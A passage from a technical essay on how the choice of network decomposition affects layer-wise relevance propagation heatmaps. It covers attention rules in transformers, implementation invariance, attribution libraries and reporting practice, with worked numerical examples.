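The IMDB results only partly support this. Fixing attention in layer 9 alone raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.28, but fixing it in layer 11 or 12 alone lowered the correlation to 0.21 or 0.23. Late layers such as these had benefited most on the other dataset, even though the network had the same design. The best results on IMDB, about 0.30, came from fixing attention in the first seven, eight or nine layers.

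The deletion gap is also sensitive to single layers. On SST it was 0.98 when attention was fixed in every layer except the first, and 0.79 when it was fixed in all layers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the softmax either, because AttnLRP also halves the relevance at each product. Every route through the values therefore loses half its relevance at each attention layer, compared with skip connections, which may explain some of the difference in correlation.

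### Finding the subject of a verb

In their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues tested heatmaps on subject-verb agreement. They took more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". For the sentences that the model got right, they explained the difference between its scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, and counted how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

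| Model | LRP with fixed attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 78% | – | 8% |
| BERT-large | 56% | 64% | – | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% | 87% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% | 89% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 69% | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 75% | 89% | 61% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit also holds attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed. It assigns each MLP's contribution to the MLP as a whole instead of tracing it back to the tokens. The methods that fix attention weights did best on GPT-2, but AttnLRP did best on Llama 3 by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have similar components.

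On BERT-base, AttnLRP identified the subject better, while in the sentiment experiment CP-LRP matched leave-one-out better. These results are compatible because the tasks and the standards of success differ. The grammar test assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form does so because of the subject. That is reasonable for these sentences, but a heatmap that correctly showed the model relying on another word would score lower.

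### Newer tests on images

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much relevance each attention rule preserves in image transformers. Fixed attention preserved 0.82 and AttnLRP's softmax rule 0.29. They conclude that AttnLRP produces a sharper picture but does not really divide the score. The design of this comparison favours fixed attention, because a method that sends no relevance into the softmax cannot lose any there. The comparison also counts the constant's share as lost. In the example above, the softmax alone absorbed 1.302 of 3.193, although the output was fully accounted for.

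The better method for locating objects depended on the model. On ViT-B, a standard image transformer, the most relevant pixel fell on the object in 78% of 100 images with AttnLRP and 70% with HiLRP, which holds attention fixed. On DeiT-B, a transformer with a very similar design, the figures were 84% with AttnLRP and 90% with HiLRP.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports a test of a more extreme alternative, letting the full gradient through the attention block. With fixed attention, the paper's best-localising configuration on a ViT-B network scored 0.711 for placing relevance on the object. Using the full gradient lowered this to 0.624. The settings had been chosen for localisation, which may have helped the version with fixed attention. The test is also weak evidence about AttnLRP, which halves each product instead of using the full gradient.

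### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

*Attribution graphs*, which trace how a language model's internal features lead to its next word, also rely on fixed attention. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from more interpretable features, and added correction terms to keep the output for the prompt the same. They also held all attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then linear, and equals the first feature's activation times a fixed number.

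The graph shows which information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to the tokens they did, a limitation that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues named. When a model completes a name that appeared earlier in the prompt, the graph traces the answer to the earlier copy but leaves out how the model found it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph can show a head copying the letter of the right answer without showing what marked that answer as right.

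Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so once the normalisation denominators are fixed, it splits into a sum with one term for each pairing of a feature from the attending token with a feature from the attended token. The largest terms show which pairs led the head to attend to that token.

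Scoring pairs avoids having to divide each product between the query and the key. The result is a list with a number for each pair instead of each token, so it is harder to display than a heatmap. It explains only the scores before the softmax, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens, so explaining the weight means comparing several of these lists.

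## Is dependence on the decomposition a defect?

Dependence on the decomposition is usually a defect in a heatmap over inputs. Readers use such a heatmap to learn which pixels or words produced a score, and rewriting the network without changing its outputs should not change the answer. This reasoning does not apply to explanations of hidden neurons, because two equivalent networks may have different hidden neurons. A method that gives equivalent networks the same explanation can still explain them badly, and no theory so far identifies one correct way to decompose a network.

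### The case for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance partly from the meaning of the word "attribution". To attribute an output is to assign credit or blame for it to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to how the network computes the output. Implementation invariance is also implicit in the cost-sharing theory they draw on, because that theory works directly from the formula for a project's cost.

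They also argue that an explanation should not depend on accidents of training. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so several settings of the parameters can give the same function, and which one training reaches may depend on the random starting values.

The training argument is weaker than it looks. The simplest ways to change a network's parameters without changing its function are to reorder or rescale its neurons, and most LRP rules give the same scores after either change. Two training runs also rarely produce exactly the same function, so the axiom seldom applies to separately trained networks. The axiom matters more when someone rewrites a network after training, for example by merging batch normalisation into a convolution.

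### Does propagation explain the computation?

A defender of LRP can reply that it explains how a network computes its output, not only which function it computes. Montavon and colleagues designed deep Taylor decomposition to exploit the network's structure. If two networks compute the same function in different ways, different heatmaps might be informative.

Merging two linear layers is a good test of this reply. In the earlier detour example, where the two-layer network adds and then subtracts $x_2$, the positive-only rule gives $x_2$ a third of the relevance before merging and none after. The two-layer network does perform extra steps, but the heatmap misrepresents them because it includes the path on which $x_2$ raised the output and omits the path that cancelled it.

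The two ways of writing a maximum differ more meaningfully. One network starts from $x_1$ and has a correcting neuron that raises the output to $x_2$ if $x_2$ is larger. The other starts from $x_2$ and has a neuron that raises the output to $x_1$ if $x_1$ is larger. At $(3,1)$, removing the correcting neuron leaves the first network's output at 3 but lowers the second's to 1. The mechanisms therefore differ, and so do the positive-only heatmaps. But nobody could infer from the second network's scores of 2 and 1 that it has a correcting neuron.

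LRP-0 gives the inputs the same scores in both networks, but it gives the correcting neuron a relevance of 0 in the first network and 2 in the second. A method can therefore be invariant at the inputs and still describe the mechanism at the hidden neurons.

Many differences in mechanism that people care about are also differences in function. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset carries a photographer's stamp. One network might recognise the horse and another the stamp, and both would give the same answers on every photograph in the dataset. These networks are not functionally equivalent, because removing the stamp would change only the second one's answer. The axiom therefore allows a method to give them different heatmaps.

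A rule's sensitivity to rewriting doesn't make it sensitive to what the network does. The positive-only rule can respond to a harmless merge and still miss a change in the network's answers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a Relation Network to answer questions about pictures and compared 1,000 heatmaps made with this rule. The heatmaps barely changed when the answer being explained was replaced with a wrong one of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". They changed when the question changed, because the network feeds its encoding of the question into the layers that compare objects. Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone altered the final layers to predict spheres instead of cubes, the heatmap would not show it.

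Keeping the hidden steps preserves more information about the computation. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through a network, not just the resulting pixel scores. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the routes changed clearly even where the heatmaps still looked alike. Gibaru and Nyiri traced relevance from parts of 200 cat and dog photographs through VGG-16. The head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and the two relied on largely different channels. An explanation that names channels has to depend on the network's implementation, so the axiom of implementation invariance is a poor standard for it.

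### Can rewriting remove the accidental differences?

Another reply is to rewrite networks into a standard form before explaining them. If equivalent networks always reached the same form, their heatmaps would agree under any rule. Merging adjacent linear layers does this for the detour, since both versions become $y=x_1$.

But merging linear layers cannot unify the two versions of the maximum, or the pair of networks that subtract the same constant in different places, because a ReLU separates the linear steps in each of these networks. You et al. add that merging batch normalisation does not address the products and softmax in a transformer.

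Treating a whole ReLU network as a single affine map $Wx+b$ near each input would remove every difference between the explanations of equivalent networks, because they share the same $W$ and $b$ away from the kinks. But it would also lose the steadier heatmaps that led people to split the network into layers.

A practical rewrite therefore has to stop somewhere in between, and someone has to judge which differences are accidental. This is easy for two adjacent linear layers but harder when the rewrite would remove a hidden neuron that a researcher wants to study.

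### Which LRP rules are invariant?

In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey state that LRP is implementation-invariant "only for the standard rules applied to specific architecture families" and that custom rules can break the property. This is partly right, because LRP-0 is invariant on ReLU networks if the biases keep their shares of the relevance.

The gamma rule is also on their list of common LRP rules, yet merging the layers of the detour network changes its scores, even though those layers are all linear. Whether a rule is standard therefore matters less than whether it treats positive and negative contributions differently, how it handles biases, and which activations the network has.

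Their summary tables are also inconsistent. One lists LRP with standard rules and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as invariant, while another lists both as only conditionally invariant. The second is correct, since the best-known counterexample to DeepLIFT's invariance uses the Rescale rule on two small ReLU networks. Sarpong and Commey limit the match between LRP-epsilon and gradient times input to networks without biases. This is stricter than necessary, because the match also holds with biases that keep their shares.

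### Is invariance enough?

A method that divides the output equally among all the inputs satisfies implementation invariance, and its scores add up to the output, but the scores explain nothing. Invariance is therefore not much use as a criterion unless it is combined with other requirements.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman about methods that meet four conditions: networks that compute the same function get the same explanation, irrelevant inputs get zero, the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline input, and the explanation of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their explanations. The methods that satisfy all four are path methods and averages of them over several paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) report that others have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and prove its uniqueness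 from different sets of axioms.

Integrated gradients scores do not depend on the decomposition, but they still depend on the baseline, which the function does not determine. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$ from a baseline of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from a baseline of $(1,0)$.

The axiom also covers only networks that are exactly equivalent. Consider

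$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin\big(1000\,(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

The function $g$ never differs from $x_1$ by more than 0.01. At $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(1,0)$ for $x_1$ but $(11,-10)$ for $g$. This happens because the ripple in $g$ is tiny but steep, and the path from the baseline runs along the line where its slope is greatest. Leave-one-out gives nearly the same scores for both functions. Since separately trained networks are at best nearly equivalent, implementation invariance does little to keep accidents of training from changing the attributions.

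Tests on real networks also show that invariance is not enough. In experiments by You and colleagues, integrated gradients correlated negatively with leave-one-out on linear attention and hardly at all on BERT. They conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient. Their results support the second part of that claim, although masking a word may give the network an input unlike its training data. Integrated gradients also did worst in their deletion tests, so the problem is not only the comparison with leave-one-out.

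Invariance is necessary only in a narrow sense. Leave-one-out is itself invariant, so a method that always matched it exactly would have to be invariant too. But CP-LRP, which came closest to matching it on BERT, is not guaranteed to be invariant.

### Shifting the pixels

Some methods whose explanations stay the same when the network's parts are regrouped give different explanations when only the numerical coding of the picture changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks that classified handwritten digits with identical weights and identical outputs. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1, while the second took the same values shifted to between −1 and 0, and its first-layer biases cancelled the shift. Many methods still gave different explanations for the same digit.

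For example, suppose a single neuron computes $3x_1 + x_2$ and the pixels are $(0.2, 0.8)$, so the output is 1.4. Subtracting 1 from each pixel gives $(-0.8, -0.2)$, and adding a bias of 4 restores the output to 1.4.

| Method | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.4, −0.2) |
| LRP-0, bias kept | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.4, −0.2) |
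| Positive-only, bias kept | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.4, −0.2) |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Leave-one-out, pixel set to zero | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.4, −0.2) |

Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. Most of the methods therefore switch from comparing the picture with a black image to comparing it with a white one. Integrated gradients passes if its baseline is recoded along with the pixels. Even leave-one-out, the standard in many of these comparisons, fails if it replaces a pixel with zero instead of a fixed colour.

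Implementation invariance allows these changes because the two networks take different numbers as input, so they are not the same function. Kindermans and colleagues propose a separate requirement, *input invariance*, under which an explanation should respond to a transformation of the input only as the network does.

The test also shows that choosing where the network begins is part of the decomposition. If we include the subtraction as a first layer and propagate relevance back through it, the whole system again computes $3x_1+x_2$ from the original pixels, and gradient times input and LRP-0 return to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The positive-only rule does not return to its original attribution, because it has already given all the relevance to the bias.

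Comparing a picture with a white baseline is a legitimate choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers do not state the baseline, or present the result as the only correct one. By that standard, the danger with gradient times input and LRP-0 is that the pixel coding sets the baseline without anyone choosing it.

### Is there a principle that selects the cut?

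Deep Taylor decomposition was an early attempt to give LRP a mathematical foundation. When Montavon and colleagues expand a whole classifier, they describe the root point, a point where the function is zero, as the only free variable. The deep version repeats the expansion at each layer, so it takes the layers as given, and the choice of root point determines the LRP rule for that layer. If two equivalent networks have different layers, the theory gives each its own explanation and no reason to prefer one.

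Montavon and colleagues justify decomposing the network by layer as divide and conquer, since a deep network consists of simpler functions. Sixt and Landgraf object that this is only a loose motivation. Deep Taylor decomposition has no result comparable to the one for Shapley values, which follow uniquely from four axioms.

They also prove that cutting the network into layers does not enlarge the region in which a root point is valid. At any layer, this region is no larger than the linear region of the network above that layer.

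In one test of a small untrained network, only 38.7% of the root points chosen by the gamma rule, with a gamma of 1, had the same gradient as the input, a necessary condition for being in the same linear region. In addition, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they could not explain that output. One random network is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But since suitable root points could justify almost any explanation, the theory does not determine which rule to use.

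Gibaru and Nyiri (November 2026) instead derive LRP from *entropic optimal transport*, a theory of how to move a quantity from one place to another while staying close to a reference plan. Here the quantity is relevance, and conservation limits how it can move. The reference plan is each input's share of the contributions to a neuron in the forward pass. *Relative entropy* measures how far a proposed division of relevance departs from those shares.

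Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4. Dividing the relevance into 2 and 2 would conserve it, but the relative entropy would be

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{3/4} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4} \approx 0.14 .$$

Dividing it into 3 and 1, as the proportional rule does, gives zero, the smallest possible value. Using only the positive contributions as the reference gives the positive-only rule, and an extension to signed contributions gives LRP-0.

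This puts several rules into one framework, but choosing the reference amounts to choosing the rule. Measuring the entropy over individual connections, instead of over each neuron's division, produces another rule, which Gibaru and Nyiri call Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. They compare the rules experimentally, using measures such as faithfulness and localisation.

The theory does not determine the decomposition, because the flow runs over a computational graph that is already given. In the detour example, the positive-only rule has zero relative entropy on both the two-layer graph and the merged one, so minimising relative entropy cannot determine whether $x_2$ should receive a third of the relevance or none.

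*Playing the Network Backward* describes propagation as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. At each neuron they decide whether to stop or where to go next. In the version that reproduces the gradient, the turn stays with the same player after a positive weight and passes to the opponent after a negative one. Routes with larger weights count for more. The gradient at an input is the weighted number of visits on the first player's turn minus the weighted number on the opponent's. A second version, which rewards players for spreading their choices over several routes, reproduces the alpha-beta rules.

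In the detour, the first game reaches $x_2$ once on each player's turn, so its gradient is $1-1=0$. In the merged network, neither player reaches $x_2$, so the gradient is $0-0=0$. The two games differ but give the same gradient. The positive-only rule discards the routes with negative contributions before this subtraction.

The game thus shows where the disagreement comes from, but the players need a graph before they can move, and each way of writing the network gives a different graph. For attention, the researchers choose the decomposition themselves by holding the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, and treating the attention product and the layer that computes the values as a single step.

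## How should a decomposition be chosen, checked and reported?

Most people who make a heatmap let a software library divide the network. The library's defaults determine much of the decomposition: what counts as a part, which rule each part follows, and what happens to a part that has no rule. Some libraries match rules to layers, some alter the gradient, and one works on the smallest operations in the code. The decisions left to the user depend on which approach the library takes.

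### Matching rules to layers

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced Zennit, a library for PyTorch networks. These networks consist of modules, such as convolutions and activations, and Zennit treats each module as a part. When PyTorch computes a gradient, Zennit replaces the numbers that a module would pass back with relevance computed by an LRP rule.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes the two choices a user makes knowingly. The user picks a composite, which assigns a rule to each type of layer. The EpsilonPlus composite, for example, uses the positive-only rule in convolutions and LRP-epsilon in fully connected layers. The user can also add a canonizer, which merges batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer while the library computes the heatmap, and then restores the network.

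Other choices are easy to make without noticing. Biases absorb a share of the relevance unless the user sets them to zero, and max pooling sends all the relevance to the largest input. The guide's examples start the relevance at 1 instead of the score, so a conservation check has to compare the total with 1.

The riskiest default is that Zennit uses the ordinary gradient for layers without a rule, which multiplies the relevance by the layer's slope. For batch normalisation the slope is the channel's scale, so a scale of 3 triples the relevance and a negative scale reverses its sign. This happens if someone uses EpsilonPlus on a network with batch normalisation and forgets the canonizer. Zennit's issue list includes a June 2022 request for a warning when the library falls back on the gradient, and the request was still open in May 2024. A separate GitHub report says DenseNet does not work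 correctly in Zennit without canonizers.

Skip connections can cause a similar problem, because programmers often write the addition as a plus sign instead of a module. Zennit then has nothing to attach a rule to, and the ordinary gradient copies the full relevance into both branches. If every other layer conserved relevance, the total would double at each of ResNet-18's eight blocks, growing by a factor of $2^8 = 256$. Zennit's canonizer for ResNets prevents this by replacing each addition with an explicit module.

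Other libraries handle these cases differently. The Julia library ExplainabilityMethods checks by default whether a model is compatible with LRP. *On-the-fly Modifications*, from the documentation for AttnLRP's software, LXT, describes wrapping modules with rules and replacing other operations in the network's graph, though the tool for this cannot trace some models.

### Altering the gradient

A programmer can replace the layer-by-layer calculation throughout a network by marking parts of the computation as constants and computing gradient times input, as described earlier for halved products and normalisation denominators. For an activation, the programmer can write $f(z)$ as $z$ times the ratio $f(z)/z$ and mark the ratio as a constant. Linear layers that follow LRP-0 need no change.

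Arras and colleagues proved that this approach reproduces the LRP rules and extended it to AttnLRP. Their version ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

The user still decides what to hold fixed, and any step they forget keeps its ordinary gradient. Nishankar and colleagues try to make this decision routine in HiLRP, which uses the approach for image transformers. They sort a network's operations into four types: linear maps, products of two signals, normalisations or gates, and steps that only move numbers around. Each type has one rule, so supporting a new network mostly means labelling its modules. But the state update in a model like Mamba would need a further rule, and some normalisations in MobileViT-v2 still have no satisfactory one.

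### Is the finest cut neutral?

Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for primitive operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for layers. Their software, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 of these operations. It follows the graph that PyTorch builds to compute gradients, so it needs no list of rules for each new architecture.

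The main difficulty is that PyTorch discards some of the numbers LRP needs. For example, the gradient of $a+b$ does not depend on $a$ or $b$, so PyTorch does not need to store them, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the graph until it reaches stored values. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those, then divides the relevance and passes it down. Across 15 architectures, DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of 31,465 operations.

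Lee and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those of existing LRP software and integrated gradients. In the first four tests below, they measured the deletion gap, as in the BERT experiment, and a larger gap is better. In the last three, they measured the share of questions for which the most relevant word or word piece lay inside the correct answer.

| Test | DynamicLRP | Existing LRP software | Integrated gradients |
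|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2, movie reviews | 3.18 | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.2, Wikipedia | 2.59 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
| BERT, questions | 58% | 52% | 44% |
| RoBERTa-large, questions | 94% | – | 35% |
| Flan-T5-large, questions | 95% | – | 80% |

DynamicLRP did at least as well as the existing software on images and BERT, but clearly worse than AttnLRP on Llama. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because DynamicLRP spreads relevance over more of the influential tokens, while the test gives higher scores when relevance is concentrated on a few. We cannot tell from the experiment whether a finer decomposition helps, because the methods may differ in their rules as well as their parts. The clearest result is that DynamicLRP works on more networks, since the existing software did not support two of them.

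Even when a network is decomposed into primitive operations, the choice of decomposition can affect the explanation. DynamicLRP divides relevance at an addition in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. Suppose a network adds 3, −2 and 1, and the relevance is 2. If it computes $(3-2)+1$, both sides of the last addition equal 1 and get relevance 1, so the three terms get 0.6, 0.4 and 1. If it computes $3+(-2+1)$, the terms get 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The plain proportional rule gives 3, −2 and 1 either way.

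The primitives also vary in size, from single additions to whole normalisation layers and a fused operation that performs an entire attention step. A programmer can write the same attention layer with the fused operation or with separate multiplications and a softmax, and the software starts from different parts in each case. The finest decomposition is therefore another choice, made partly by whoever wrote the network's code.

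### Choosing a cut

No tool provides a neutral starting point, so the choice of decomposition has to depend on the question and the evidence. Merging adjacent linear steps is a sensible first move, because whether a linear step is written as one layer or two gives no information about the inputs. The rules should be tuned after merging, since the best gamma on VGG-13 depended on whether the network was merged. If merging makes the heatmaps worse, as it did for EfficientNet-B0 with the alpha-2-beta-1 rule, another rule is worth trying before undoing the merge.

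In transformers, normalisation denominators should stay fixed. For attention, it makes sense to test both CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the model being explained, because the better method has differed between model families. The decomposition can stop at a hidden layer if the goal is to find which region mattered. Calculating how many points of the score came from each pixel requires continuing to the input and accounting for the biases.

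### What the checks can miss

To check conservation, HiLRP records the total relevance at each stage of the network, which shows where relevance disappears. Biases may have absorbed some of it, so Arras and colleagues suggest setting them all to zero as a test. The inputs' relevance should then add up to the score, except for what the softmax absorbs under AttnLRP. Passing this check is little evidence that each input's share is right, and Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that guarantee conservation by design.

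*Missing rules.* HiLRP stops with an error if any normalisation runs without its rule. Nishankar and colleagues added this check after finding that timm, a popular collection of image models, defines its own variants of normalisation layers, which a rule written for the standard ones can miss. A scan like this shows only that a rule exists, not that it suits the layer. A scan of modules alone would also miss an addition written as a plus sign in the code.

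*Removing inputs in order of relevance* tests the ranking but ignores the amounts, so a heatmap that sums to zero can do well. The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and the altered images may be unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a heatmap can seem faithful because the network handles such images poorly.

Nishankar and colleagues tested a related measure, faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and compares the fall in the network's score with the relevance removed. Across 118 combinations of network and method, the average correlation ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. These averages may contain a weak signal, since the random error of an average over 100 images would be about 0.023. Nishankar and colleagues call them noise because they compare them with the variation between single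 images, which was about 0.23. Even so, correlations this close to zero are little help in choosing a method. Not every removal test on transformers has this problem, as the ordered removal in DynamicLRP's experiments clearly separated the methods on ViT-B.

*Leave-one-out* measures a real effect on the output, but it needs one run of the network per input, which is 50,176 runs for the pixels of a 224×224 image. It also underrates repeated evidence, as in the long movie reviews. Shapley values reduce this problem. Nishankar and colleagues estimated them by adding image segments in 64 random orders for each of 50 images, and compared the rankings.

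| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, was close to HiLRP except on EfficientViT-B2. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so only the EfficientViT-B2 gap is clearly larger than chance. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP without the extra rules, so it doesn't show whether adding the rules improved agreement with Shapley values.

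The extra rules improved localisation on every network except Swin-B, and the most relevant pixel fell on the object in 96% to 98% of images on all five networks. But this test is easy because most of the objects are large and central. Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, computed without using the image, had the best average precision of all.

### Rewriting the network as a test

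None of these checks directly measures how much a heatmap depends on the cut, though a further test could. This test is a suggestion, not an established procedure, but it extends the comparison You and colleagues made between two versions of a linear-attention network.

The first step is to rewrite the network without changing its function, for example by merging batch normalisation, splitting a linear layer in two, or replacing a fused attention step with separate operations. The outputs of the two versions should agree to within rounding error on every test image. The next step is to recompute the heatmaps with the same rules and report their average correlation with the originals. Gradient times input is a good control because its correlation should be 1. If it isn't, the rewrite or the software has an error.

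The correlation needs a baseline, such as the correlation between heatmaps for two different categories on the same image. If a rewrite changes the heatmap as much as changing the category does, the heatmap can't support claims about what distinguishes the categories. The totals should be reported with the correlation, because correlation ignores any overall change in scale. This test can't replace the others, because a method that always highlights the centre of the image would pass it. Passing with one rewrite also doesn't guarantee passing with another.

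### What to report, with an example

Under Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist, authors state the model, the score being explained, what counts as an input, and whether they clipped, smoothed or rescaled the values before drawing them. To reproduce an LRP heatmap, another person also needs the details of how they split the network into parts.

As an example, a small network takes a row of four pixels with values 3, 1, 2 and 4. Its one convolution has two kernels, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with a stride of 2 and no padding or bias. The convolution outputs 4 and 6 in the first channel, and −2 and 2 in the second. Batch normalisation maps each output $u$ to $0.5u+1$ in the first channel, giving 3 and 4, and to $-2u$ in the second, giving 4 and −4. A ReLU changes the −4 to 0, and the output layer adds the four values with weights of 1 and no bias, so the score is 11.

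| What to state | In this example |
|---|---|
| Score and starting relevance | The single output, 11 |
| Merged layers | Batch normalisation, merged into the convolution |
| Biases | They receive no share |
| Rule for each part | Positive-only in the convolution; unchanged through the ReLU; LRP-epsilon with a negligible constant in the output layer |
| Quantities held fixed | The stored means and variances of the batch normalisation |
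| Stopping layer | The four pixels |
| Display | Signed values, without rescaling |

Changing only the treatment of batch normalisation gives three different heatmaps.

| Treatment | Relevance of the four pixels | Total | Correlation with merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 6.25, 0.75, 1.33, 2.67 | 11 | 1 |
| Bypassed | 2.25, 4.75, 1.33, 2.67 | 11 | −0.35 |
| No rule, so plain gradient | 1.13, −7.63, 0.67, 1.33 | −4.5 | 0.56 |
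| *Leave-one-out, for comparison* | 5.5, −1.5, 1, −2 | 3 | 0.83 |

Going by Zennit's guide, EpsilonPlus would produce the plain-gradient row with biases set to zero, a starting relevance of 11 and no canonizer. That row fails the conservation check, because its total is −4.5 instead of 11, and a scan for missing rules would also catch the problem. The bypassed version passes both checks, even though it gives the most relevance to the second pixel, which lowered the score. In the rewrite test, the bypassed and merged versions disagree, with a correlation of −0.35. Leave-one-out scores support the merged version, correlating at 0.83 with it and −0.47 with the bypassed one.

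The treatment of biases matters less here. If biases keep their share in the merged version, the pixels get 5.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, leaving 2 for the biases. The pattern hardly changes, but the heatmap's total falls from 11 to 9, and someone trying to reproduce it could not tell why from the picture.
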